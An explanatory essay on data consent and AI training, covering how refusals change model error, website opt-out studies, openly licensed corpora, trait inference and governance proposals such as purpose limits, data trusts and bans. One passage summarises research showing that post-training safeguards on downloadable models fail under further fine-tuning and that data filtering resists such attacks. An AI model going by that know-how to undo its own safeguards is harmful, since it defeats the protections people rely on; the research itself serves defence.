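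The deletions gave the people in Ever's photos some protection, because nobody can steal the deleted pictures from the company or extract a face from the deleted models. But Paravision's newer software can still match the faces of people whose photos Everalbum deleted.

Deletion protected people more directly in the Korean case. Alipay's model scored the same customers whose records had been used to build it, so destroying the model stopped the scoring, at least until Alipay built another with proper consent. The FTC could have come closer to this protection by barring Everalbum from selling face recognition for some years, as it later barred Rite Aid from using it in shops, or by requiring the company to document where the data for each replacement model came from. The order requires Everalbum to keep records showing that it has complied and lets the FTC inspect them, but it does not require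 records of how the engineers chose the next model's design.

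## What refusals do to a model's abilities

Everalbum had to delete models it had already trained. When people refuse before training, nothing has to be unlearned, because their records never affect the model's parameters. But the model can still learn the same ability from the records of people who agreed. How much worse the model performs depends on how many people refuse, and often more on whose records are missing.

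### The learning curve

Engineers call a plot of a model's error against the number of its training records a learning curve. The error usually falls steeply at first and then flattens. A simple formula for this is:

error = floor + b × n⁻ᵃ

Here *n* is the number of records, and *b* and *a* are constants that depend on the task. The larger *a* is, the more each extra record helps. The floor is the error that remains no matter how many records the engineers add, for example because some photographs are too blurred for anyone to match.

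Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested how well such curves fit. They trained models on a small slice of large datasets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, then roughly doubled the slice again and again. Error followed a curve of this kind in all four areas. The values of *a* were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, well below the 0.5 or 1 that theorists had expected, so extra data helped less than predicted. When they kept the size of the model fixed, the curve levelled off at a floor, as in the formula.

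If a share *r* of people refuse at random, n × (1 − r) records remain. The floor stays where it was, and the rest of the error grows by a factor that depends only on *r* and *a*:

new error = floor + (old error − floor) × (1 − r)⁻ᵃ

Suppose the face matcher trained on Marta and a million other people gets 5 percent of its comparisons wrong, the floor is 2 percent, and *a* is 0.3. These three values are assumptions, though 0.3 is within the range that Hestness and colleagues measured. The part of the error above the floor is then 3 percentage points, and refusals multiply it as follows:

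| Share who refuse | Factor | New error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.11 | 5.3% |
| 50% | 1.23 | 5.7% |
| 90% | 2.00 | 8.0% |
| 99% | 3.98 | 13.9% |

If Marta alone refuses, the matcher makes about one extra mistake in every 110 million comparisons. About 96 percent of the people would have to refuse for its error to double to 10 percent.

The result depends on *a*. If 90 percent refuse, the error is 5.5 percent when *a* is 0.07 and 8.7 percent when it is 0.35. The company can make up for refusals by asking more people. If 30 percent refuse, it needs to approach about 43 percent more people to collect the same number of photographs.

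Small collections are more vulnerable to refusals. If 90 percent of a million people refuse, 100,000 remain, but the same refusal rate would leave only 60 patients in a rare-disease registry of 600. The formula may not apply there, because Hestness and colleagues found that models trained on very little data do hardly better than guessing.

### When one group refuses most

People don't refuse at random. A community that distrusts hospitals or the police, perhaps with good reason, may refuse far more often than its neighbours. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, use a formula that separates the value of a group's own records from the value of everybody's:

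group's error = floor + s × (group's own records)⁻ᵖ + t × (all records)⁻q

A face-matching model can use anyone's photographs to learn how shadows change a face, but it uses photographs of a group's members to learn which features distinguish them from each other.

Suppose 100,000 of the million people belong to a minority, and the matcher starts with an error of 5 percent for everyone. Assume again that the floor is 2 percent and that both exponents are 0.3. Assume also that 2 of the 3 percentage points above the floor depend on a group's own records, and the other one on all records. Then 90 percent of the minority and 10 percent of the majority refuse. The minority's records fall to 10,000, the majority's to 810,000, and the total to 820,000:

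| | Floor | Own records | All records | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 2 | 2 × 1.995 = 3.99 | 1 × 1.061 = 1.06 | 7.1% |
| Majority | 2 | 2 × 1.032 = 2.06 | 1 × 1.061 = 1.06 | 5.1% |

The matcher now gets about 7 percent of comparisons wrong for the minority and 5 percent for everyone else. The average error rate across all visitors is 5.3 percent, so a company that checks only the average may miss the difference between the groups.

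The model is less accurate for the minority, but the matcher is still right about 93 percent of the time when one of its members walks past the camera. The loss of accuracy affects members who agreed to take part as much as those who refused.

It matters a good deal here how much a group's error depends on its own records and how much on the total. The minority's error would be 8 percent if only its own records counted, and about 5.2 percent, the same as the majority's, if only the total counted. Rolf and colleagues measured this split on five datasets by varying each group's share of the training data. When a model sorted pictures of animals and vehicles, its accuracy on each group depended almost entirely on that group's own pictures. When a model looked for cancer in photographs of skin, pictures of patients over 55 helped with younger patients, but pictures of younger patients hardly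 helped with those over 55. In predicting book ratings, both a group's own records and the total mattered. Rolf and colleagues warn that the estimates are unstable, so they are a guide to the pattern rather than exact numbers.

Engineers can partly compensate for scarce records by giving them more weight during training. Rolf and colleagues found that this helped most when a group was nearly absent, but that a more balanced set of records worked better. On the book reviews, extra weight made the results worse.

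Evidence from medical models is mixed on whether they predict less well for groups with fewer records. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* describes a model that estimates patients' risk from their past diagnoses and medicines. The chance that it ranked a random patient who developed the cancer above one who didn't was 0.85 for White patients and 0.82 for Black patients. The researchers suspect that the gap is partly due to the smaller number of Black patients in the records. Nobody had refused in that case, but refusals would also reduce a group's records.

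*Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* reports that a model predicting which surgical patients would go on using opioids did much better for Black patients, although they made up less than 5 percent of the sample. The gap narrowed when the researchers compared Black and White patients with similar characteristics, as it did for another model. A high score for a small group may therefore reflect which of its members are in the records. If the patients whose outcomes are hardest to predict refuse consent, the model can look more accurate for their group than it is.

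### Who sets a website's opt-out

The largest experiments on refusal involve websites, because models that generate text learn mainly from web pages. Programs called crawlers copy the pages automatically. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers not to visit certain parts of the site.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains whose pages had gone into three widely used training collections. In mid-2023, sites that fully blocked at least one major AI crawler supplied about 1 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in these collections. By April 2024, the figure was 5 to 7 percent. Among the largest and best maintained sites, it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent, and news sites blocked the most.

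Owners often blocked some companies and not others. In one of the collections, the largest sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 26 percent of tokens but Meta's from only 4 percent. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found similar rules in a collection of images scraped from the web. That collection's 50 largest domains completely blocked OpenAI's training crawler for about 47 percent of the images they supplied.

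Opt-outs have since spread, though mostly among large sites. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that between July 2025 and January 2026 nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers like Google's. In October 2026, Lawenda (*Who sets the consent signal?*, 2026) checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites, including many small shops and clubs. Only 0.7 percent of the German sites and 3.8 percent of the Czech ones opted out of AI training.

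European copyright law gives these signals some force, because it lets developers mine web pages unless the rightholder has reserved that use in a machine-readable form. But Lawenda found that many site owners in the Czech Republic and Slovakia had not made the choice themselves, since platforms and hosting companies had set more than 70 percent of the opt-outs by default. When a company switched the opt-out on for its customers, 60 to 95 percent of their sites had it, compared with at most 2.1 percent when owners had to switch it on themselves. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent".

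Even a site owner who chooses carefully whether to admit crawlers does not speak for the people described on the site. A woman who wrote about her debts on a Portuguese forum can't edit the forum's robots.txt, and neither can a man whose sister posted there about his chemotherapy. The owner can block or admit crawlers without asking either of them. Experiments with website opt-outs therefore measure what a model loses when site owners refuse, which may differ from what it would lose if the people who wrote the text or are described in it refused.

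### Training without the sites that opted out

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained matching models with and without data from sites that had opted out. They started from a large collection of educational web pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had gathered over many years. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt when it visits a site, but it keeps older copies if the owner blocks crawlers later. Fan and colleagues therefore removed every page from sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the collection's tokens by 8 percent.

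They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens from one of the two versions, and gave them ten standard tests of general knowledge, reasoning and language. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5 percent, and the one trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8 percent.

The small lead comes from one language test, on which the model without those sites scored 5 points higher. On the other nine tests it was about 0.3 points behind on average, so it is safest to call the result a tie. The simple learning curve would also suggest a tie, because losing 8 percent of records at random would raise the matcher's error only from 5 percent to 5.08 percent.

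Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers to simulate the whole news industry opting out. The average score was 42.6 percent. One reason the score was not lower is that other sites republish the news, and a publisher's opt-out doesn't cover those copies. Of the pages in the full collection, 0.35 percent shared a passage of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* page. In the version that left out opted-out sites, including the newspaper's own, the share was still 0.27 percent.

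The model trained without the opted-out sites was also worse at answering questions based on tables and lists, and at spotting claims altered to mislead it. Fan and colleagues suspect that newspapers help models spot altered claims. In a 2026 study cited by Lawenda, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 percent of misinformation sites. A developer who respects every opt-out may therefore lose more reliable news than unreliable news.

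Fan and colleagues found the loss in medicine in a different experiment. They took a model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on another 100 billion. In one version, they put back the pages of nine medical sites that had opted out, including WebMD and the publisher of *JAMA*, a medical journal. This raised the score on questions from biomedical research papers from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. Putting back news or mathematics sites had no consistent effect.

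These gains are small, and a shorter version of the experiment did not show them clearly. But they fit the idea that refusals matter most where a few sources hold much of the specialised text. Fan and colleagues caution that larger models memorise more and might lose more, and that the gap could widen if more owners opt out.

### Applying opt-outs to old pages

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe a family of Swiss models that anyone can download. They trained models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They checked the robots.txt files of up to two million of the largest web domains. If a site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, they dropped its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the others.

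The method gives owners a limited way to change their minds before training starts, which is easier than removing their pages' influence afterwards. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept the pages of any site whose robots.txt file they could not find. Someone who closed her blog in 2018 no longer has that file, so her old posts may still have been used for training.

They also left some tokens out of the error calculation during training, which makes it harder for a model to learn a passage word for word. They report that this prevented verbatim copying even of passages the model had seen 128 times. Their models come close to the best fully open ones on multilingual tests, so a developer can respect opt-outs and still train a capable model. We can't tell from this comparison how much opt-outs reduced the models' abilities, because the other models differ in many ways besides their treatment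 of robots.txt.

### Training only on openly licensed text

A stricter policy is to use only text whose author or publisher has already given everyone permission to reuse it. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of this text from 30 sources, including research papers, old books, government documents, computer code and wikis. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one with 1 trillion tokens and one with 2 trillion, and compared them with models of the same size and training budget that learned from ordinary web pages.

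The model trained on 1 trillion tokens beat its rivals on more than half of the tests. It did especially well on programming and academic knowledge but worse on everyday common sense, such as choosing a sensible way to do a household task. Kandpal and colleagues think the collection has too few personal blogs, hobby pages and tutorials, which people seldom publish under open licences.

In a more tightly controlled experiment, they trained identical small models on seven collections of text. Their own collection produced the best model of the openly licensed ones. The model trained on a carefully filtered web collection scored highest on most tests, though not on those covering science and academic subjects. The choice of text therefore affected what the model was good at more than whether it worked.

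The supply of open text is also limited. To reach 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues repeated some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size, trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better on most tests. It is hard to say how far an open collection could match that performance, since Kandpal and colleagues had no comparable budget.

Removing a single valuable source can also have a noticeable effect. *Stacked from One* (2026) compares models trained with and without Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books no longer available online because of infringement claims. The models trained without it were worse at predicting text. The researchers suspect this is because the books, by expert writers, are better organised and of higher quality than text from other sources. Although Books3 wasn't removed through an opt-out, a model loses the same text either way.

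An open licence also comes from the author or publisher, who may not be the person the text describes. The Common Pile includes millions of pages of American court decisions. If one of them describes a man's bankruptcy in 1987, his case is in the collection and nobody needed his permission. Kandpal and colleagues replaced email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses with markers, which does not remove names. They also acknowledge that authors who chose an open licence may never have thought about AI training.

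### Removing a subject instead of a source

Developers can weaken a particular ability much more if they choose which training data to remove by its content. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biological knowledge that might help someone cause harm. They wanted to protect models whose parameters anyone can download, because users can train such models further and undo safeguards added at the end of training.

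Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Before training, a program searched every document for terms from a list of dangerous topics. In the strictest version, it discarded any document with at least two of these terms, which removed a little over 8 percent of the documents. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

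O'Brien and colleagues used questions about related but harmless biology to measure the result safely. On questions without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On general knowledge, they did as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the filtered models by training them further on about 300 million tokens of the missing subject, over as many as 10,000 adjustments, but the models recovered little of it. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few hundred adjustments. The filtered models also recovered much less than the models in the unlearning experiments, which regained most of what they were supposed to have forgotten.

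O'Brien's filter and Fan's opt-outs removed similar shares of the data, though one share was counted in documents and the other in tokens. The filter nearly eliminated an ability because it removed most of the collection's material on one subject. The opt-outs left general knowledge almost unchanged because the sites that opted out covered many subjects that other sites also covered. Individual refusals would have the filter's effect only if nearly everyone with material on a subject refused.

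A filtered model can still use dangerous information if it is in the question or the model can search for it. An attack that combined access to such information with further training defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried. They admit that 10,000 adjustments is not much for a determined attacker, though they expect good training material on dangerous subjects to be expensive to collect. They tested only small models and one subject. The strict filter also discarded a lot of harmless text.

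According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other teams filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. Both teams suggested that a model may need some examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that this may be true of habits like rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere, but not of precise technical facts, which appear in few documents.

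If they are right, removing data works best against abilities that depend on rare information. Face matching is unlikely to be one of them, because a model can learn it from photographs of almost any large group of people. To prevent a model from learning it, a developer would probably have to leave out nearly all photographs of faces, not just those of people who objected.

### Traits that people did not disclose

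Refusing consent for training may also do little to protect someone whose secret a finished model could infer. Target's customer never told the shop that she was pregnant, but the shop had learned from other women's purchases what pregnant customers tend to buy.

Suppose 5,000 of a shop's 100,000 customers are pregnant. The shop has learned from women who told it about their pregnancies that 40 percent of pregnant customers buy a certain combination of products, compared with 1 percent of other customers. About 2,000 pregnant customers and 950 others will buy it. If a woman who has said nothing about a pregnancy buys the combination, the chance that she is pregnant rises from 5 percent to about 68 percent (2,000 ÷ 2,950).

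Suppose the shop had learned the 40 percent figure from 1,000 women, and 90 percent of them had refused to share their purchases. With only 100 women left, the shop's estimate would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The customer's result would fall between about 61 and 72 percent, which is still high enough for the shop to send her advertisements for baby goods. These numbers are invented, but they show how other people's choices can reveal something about her even if most of them refuse.

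Researchers have tested such inferences on real records. The pancreatic cancer model used patients' past diagnoses and medicines to estimate their risk of a disease they might not yet know about. It scored 0.88 for women and 0.86 for men on patients the researchers had kept out of training. The opioid model made a similar estimate about a fact that many patients would rather keep private. Both results come from old records, not from doctors using the models in daily practice.

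Rolf and colleagues also trained a model to infer whether people earned more than $50,000 from their other answers to a 1994 US census survey. On their fitted curve, the error for men levels off at about 16 percent as the training data grows. This remaining error made up most of the model's error for men, so even many refusals to be included in the training data would have made little difference to its guesses about them.

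People can also refuse to give information when an organisation uses a model on them. Suppose Sam's hospital has a tool that works better if it knows a patient's sex and age, and Sam leaves both questions blank. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) explains that the simplest way to handle this is to guess the missing answers. The system then uses the guesses as if Sam had given them, and he may get a less accurate prediction than he would from a general model that never uses sex or age, especially if a guess is wrong.

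*Participatory Personalization in Classification* proposes a better design, in which the system shows people how much accuracy they would gain by answering, such as 0.2 percent, and skips questions that would gain them nothing. In one example, young women gain nothing by giving their sex and age, so the system drops that option. Anyone who declines can get predictions from the general model, without any guess at their answers. This respects Sam's refusal to answer the two questions, but a model given his prescriptions might still infer his approximate age.

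## Arguments over whether consent can control what models learn to do

The experiments on refusals suggest that a model can lose many people's records and keep most of its abilities. Some lawyers and philosophers had already drawn a stronger conclusion, that asking individuals for permission cannot control what AI systems become able to do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model learns an ability from many people's records.
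2. No single person's refusal removes the ability.
3. Organisations then use the model on people nobody asked.
4. Individual consent therefore cannot govern the ability.

### How a few people's answers reveal everyone else's

In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) note that Target's analysts learned what pregnant customers buy from the few who had disclosed their pregnancy by using its baby shower registry. They call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who disclose something allow a company to infer it about people who would rather not disclose it. They add that refusing protects people less the more closely those who agreed resemble the whole population. Once the resemblance is close enough, the company can infer what it wants to know about the others without asking them.

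*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) applies a similar argument to Facebook. Even if only a small percentage of its more than two billion users state their sexual orientation, the company has several million examples, enough to train a model that estimates everyone else's orientation from what they "like". Mühlhoff says a company violates someone's predictive privacy when it predicts personal information about her without her knowledge or against her will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. By this definition, an employer who rejects an applicant because a model predicts she will become depressed has violated her privacy even if the prediction is wrong.

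Mühlhoff concludes that people who consent to share their data are also deciding for many others. He suggests accepting consent as a legal ground only when sharing the data affects nobody else. Taken literally, this would rule out consent as a ground for using almost any data, since even a woman's blood group reveals something about her children. Mühlhoff would still allow useful work for a list of permitted purposes, such as health research and spam filtering, but a society would have to agree on the list.

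### Where the argument holds

Some abilities concern one person, unlike face matching and the prediction of illness, which depend on many people's records. The ability to imitate the actor who records audiobooks, for example, depends on her voice, so her refusal can do a lot to prevent it. Newer systems, however, learn to speak from other people's recordings and can then copy a voice from a short sample. To protect her, consent has to cover that sample too, which someone may supply years after the training.

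A single refusal also hardly matters, as the calculation for Marta showed. Refusals matter if enough people join in, but the number needed can be dauntingly large. In the invented example, the shop would still have had a usable estimate if a campaign had persuaded 4,900 of the 5,000 pregnant customers to refuse.

Withholding consent is more likely to limit what models learn to do where data are scarce or the people who supply them are organised. The speakers of a small language may hold nearly all the recordings of it, and a patient organisation may include most people with a rare disease. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA reached agreements with two voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ, after near-unanimous support for authorising a strike. According to Pistilli and Trevelin, the deals let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how the companies use their voices, though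 it is unclear how far this protects them. The companies could have trained on other people's voices, so the union got its members better terms but did not prevent anyone from generating speech.

It is common to use models on people without asking them, but the law can change that. In Illinois, a company needs a person's written release before its camera measures their face, regardless of whose photographs trained the face-matching model. If the company obeys the law, it won't use the model on anyone who refuses. Even Mühlhoff's definition of predictive privacy depends partly on the will of the person the prediction is about.

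Asking for consent at deployment is also difficult. Target could not have asked only the customers it thought were pregnant, because it would already have made the prediction, just as the door camera had to measure Nadia's face to find out that she had not agreed. Target would have had to ask every customer, before analysing any purchases, whether it could guess at things they had not told it. People who need something may also be unable to refuse. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, point out that insurance applicants often have to consent to such an assessment or their application fails.

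The sceptics have shown that refusing to let data be used for training rarely controls what models can do. Refusing deployment can still work, but only for people who know about the model and are in a position to refuse.

### What a refusal protects

A defender of consent can also reply that controlling what models learn to do was never the main purpose of consent. If soldiers force a man to work on a dam, he has a complaint even if the dam would have been built without him. Likewise, Marta can still complain that the company should have asked her, even though a million other people agreed.

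This reply seems right, but it concedes that a company could honour every refusal and still build a system that most people would have voted against. Barocas and Nissenbaum don't want to abolish consent either. They point to medicine, where a patient signs a form only after reviewers have decided that a study is worth its risks, so her signature is not her only protection. Online, a click has often been the only safeguard. They want society to decide which choices companies may offer people.

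In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) argues that people rarely understand what they are agreeing to. This problem would remain even if refusing consent did control what models learn to do. On his blog, TeachPrivacy, he writes that after a quarter century studying privacy he still doesn't know enough to make thoughtful choices. To judge the risks properly, he would have to question the engineers and review the algorithms and data-transfer agreements of thousands of organisations. He thinks the European opt-in rule is better than treating silence as agreement, but that the constant requests wear people out.

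Solove would keep consent but weaken it. Under his proposal for "murky consent", an organisation would get only a restricted licence to use data, and regulators could declare the consent invalid. The organisation would also have duties to ask properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risks. Under such a rule, people who agreed to Everalbum's pop-up about photo albums could have complained that they never expected to help build a security product, without having to show that the company had lied. The rule might have helped their friends in the pictures less, because those friends had not agreed to anything.

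### Scope, time and the autonomy trap

Pistilli and Trevelin combine several of these objections. They describe a problem of scope, which is that nobody can foresee everything a model will produce from their data. They also describe a problem of time: data is difficult to withdraw after training, developers keep training models after release, and the text and images that models generate can end up in the training data of later ones. The original permission has less and less to do with what happens to the data, a process they call "consent decay".

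The "autonomy trap" argument is that people may use their freedom to consent in ways that leave them with fewer choices. For example, someone who lets lenders train on her financial history helps build a system that may later rate her a bad risk and limit her access to credit or housing.

The trap is real, but refusing consent would probably not have kept the customer out of it. The lender could still have built nearly the same system from other customers' records and scored her when she applied for a loan. Her case is therefore better evidence for the sceptical argument than for the idea that consent defeats itself. The actor is a better example of the trap, because a synthetic voice that damages her reputation may depend on recordings she supplied.

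Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that a "consent gap" separates agreeing to an initial use of data from agreeing to everything a model may produce. They would shift responsibility to developers and governments. They favour Catherine Flick's proposal to apply Manson and O'Neill's idea of consent as a waiver to information technology. Society would first set rules for developers, and a person could then consent to relax one of them in a particular case. Pistilli and Trevelin leave open what the rules should be.

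### Limiting a model to its purpose

Several proposals would supply such rules. They differ in who decides and when:

| Proposal | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits on models | The developer states a purpose and a regulator supervises | Before training, and again when someone reuses the model |
| Democratic control | A public body that answers to the people affected | Before anyone collects the data, and while the body uses them |
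| Data trust | Trustees who act for the people in the data | When a developer asks for access |
| Community consent | The group's own government or council | Before collection and before each new kind of study |
| Ban | Legislators | Before anyone may build or use the system |

Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a lawyer, imagine a university hospital that trains a model to detect psychiatric illness from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteered in order to improve treatment. The hospital could then sell the model to an insurance company, which might run it on people who call its hotline. The hospital could also pass on the data and let the insurer train its own model. The GDPR limits organisations to using personal data for purposes compatible with the one they collected it for, but this limit does not apply to anonymous data or model parameters.

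Under their proposal, developers could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone who trained on a dataset would have to find out those purposes. Developers would also have to consider how others might reuse the model, and register it publicly if they identified a high-risk use. A regulator could then stop them from publishing the model's parameters and require them to offer access through their own computers, where they could refuse unsuitable users.

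Texas law, by contrast, regulates stored face measurements but not the model trained on them. A purpose limit would have applied to Everalbum before it trained anything. People gave Ever their photos for storage, so under that limit the company could not have used them to train Paravision's product, whether or not it had misled anyone.

A purpose limit does little if the stated purpose is broad. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to "health-related research", and a company that screens embryos for disease could argue that its work qualifies. A chatbot's developer might state a purpose as broad as answering questions. Enforcement would also be hard, because a regulator would have to discover which model an insurer was running on its hotline, and nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. Still, a legal limit would give the insurer a reason not to use the model, and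 it would let the hospital make its volunteers a promise that bound the model's later owners.

European law has not adopted the proposal. The AI Act treats pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, so the insurer would have to follow rules on testing and oversight, but the Act would not require its purpose to match what the patients had agreed to. In an Oxford talk on the proposal, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) still described the reuse of trained models as outside the scope of both the GDPR and the AI Act. The European Health Data Space comes closer to the proposal by forbidding people who obtain records under its permits from using them for advertising, or for decisions that would deny someone a job offer or raise their insurance premium. It is less clear how these limits apply to a model already trained on the records.

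### Deciding together

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) explains why even strong individual rights leave some people unprotected. She imagines Adam, a former gang member who regrets his past and posts pictures of his tattoos to help identify other members. A company uses the pictures to develop tattoo recognition software, and the police detain Ben because he has the same tattoo. Because Adam agreed to share the pictures and approves of the result, giving him more control over his data would not help Ben.

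Companies collect people's data largely because it helps them predict what others will do. Viljoen therefore rejects the comparison between data's effects on other people and pollution, which factory owners would avoid if they could. She wants public institutions to weigh the interests of everyone affected.

Her main example is a public water authority in a dry region, which records each household's water use to share water fairly in a drought. Cate objects because she expects the resulting rules to restrict her. Opting out would not help her, since the authority can estimate her use from similar households. If many people opted out, its plans could become less fair and accurate, and poorer districts, where shortages are most likely, would suffer most.

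Viljoen argues that the authority may make collection compulsory if the institution gives proper weight to the interests of Cate and the poorer districts. A private company that recorded the same data to sell to advertisers and insurers would lack this justification. Households could perhaps refuse or demand payment, but they would have no say in what the company did to them as a group.

Foresight resembles the water authority more than the company, because it ran inside a public health service and might have benefited the whole population. But the programme's own board approved it, and the GPs' advisers apparently never saw the plan. Viljoen's approach would have required a public decision before anyone trained a model of nearly every illness, and the decision might well have been yes. Asking 57 million people separately could have shown how many were willing to supply their records, but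 it could not have settled whether the health service should have such a model or who should be allowed to run it.

Mühlhoff would also give groups versions of the GDPR's individual rights, so they could demand information about a model and have it corrected or deleted if it discriminated. With such a right, poorer patients at the American hospital could have asked how often the lung model missed their cancers. SACHRP expects review boards to leave this kind of group harm out of their reviews.

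Smaller bodies, such as data trusts, could make some of these decisions. In a data trust, people hand control of their data to trustees who have a legal duty to act in their interests. UK Biobank resembles a data trust, but as a charity it must pursue its charitable purpose, and its volunteers do not elect its board. Trustees chosen by the volunteers could have refused the insurers' applications for access, or limited how insurers later used the algorithms.

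A community with its own government can also give or refuse permission as a group. The Havasupai council could have refused the schizophrenia research if the researchers had been required to ask it again. Pregnant shoppers and people with depression have no council, and it is hard to say who could speak for them.

A trust might also protect its members at the expense of others. Mühlhoff warns that even a cooperative run by its community could train models that people later use to discriminate against minorities. If Adam and his friends formed a trust for pictures of tattoos, Ben would probably not be a member.

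### Bans

Legislators can also forbid a practice outright. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. The ban applies whether or not the people in the pictures object or know about the scraping. If the rule had existed when Clearview began, the company could not lawfully have used such a system in the EU to build its database.

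The ban does not restrict the ability to match two faces. But a face-matching system can identify a stranger only with a collection of photographs that includes her, and the ban targets one way of assembling that collection. It would not have stopped Everalbum, whose users uploaded the pictures themselves. This article probably also would not stop a company from licensing Marta's photographs from the photo-sharing site and training on them.

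Article 5 also forbids employers to use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer in France could not score call-centre staff on how cheerful they look, even if every worker had signed a consent form, though an employer in Texas might be able to. Disregarding consent makes sense here because workers may have to sign to keep their jobs, as with the fingerprint releases in Illinois.

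Bans are simpler for the people they protect than a menu setting or a consent form. But legislators have to either foresee a practice or wait until a company like Clearview makes it notorious, and a company with no offices or customers in Europe may ignore the ban.

### Can a group overrule one person?

Critics can object that all these schemes let other people decide about someone's data. Cate would have to supply her water records because the authority had decided to collect them. Solove has a similar worry about replacing consent with government rules. Some people gladly trade their data for discounts or let an app track them, and he thinks autonomy requires some freedom to make even poor choices.

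One reply is that other people already decide. Ben had no say in what Adam posted, and the pregnant customer had no say in what other women told the shop. At present the company and its willing customers decide between them, but under democratic control Ben and the pregnant customer would at least have a vote.

Voting does little to protect a permanent minority, however. If most voters want the police to have the tattoo software, Ben will lose the vote too. Viljoen recognises that some minority interests need special concern, and contrasts the water authority, which must obey constitutional limits, with a company that faces none. Any workable scheme probably needs some rights that no majority can remove, such as a right to challenge a prediction before the police act on it.

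Individual and collective control are also easier to combine than the dispute suggests. A group can forbid a use, as the European Union has done with emotion detection at work, without requiring anyone to hand over data. When it permits a use, it can still let individuals keep their own records out. If one person's refusal hardly affects a model, as sceptics argue, then developers lose little by honouring it. A health service that decided publicly to train a model like Foresight could let scattered objectors opt out with little loss of accuracy.

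Refusals do more harm when they cluster, as in the example where 90 percent of a minority refused and the matcher made more mistakes on its members. If most households in one district joined Cate in refusing, the authority would know too little to plan for that district. It would then have a stronger case for compulsion, but it should first find out why people there refuse. If they fear that the authority will use the records against them, taking the records by force would confirm that fear.
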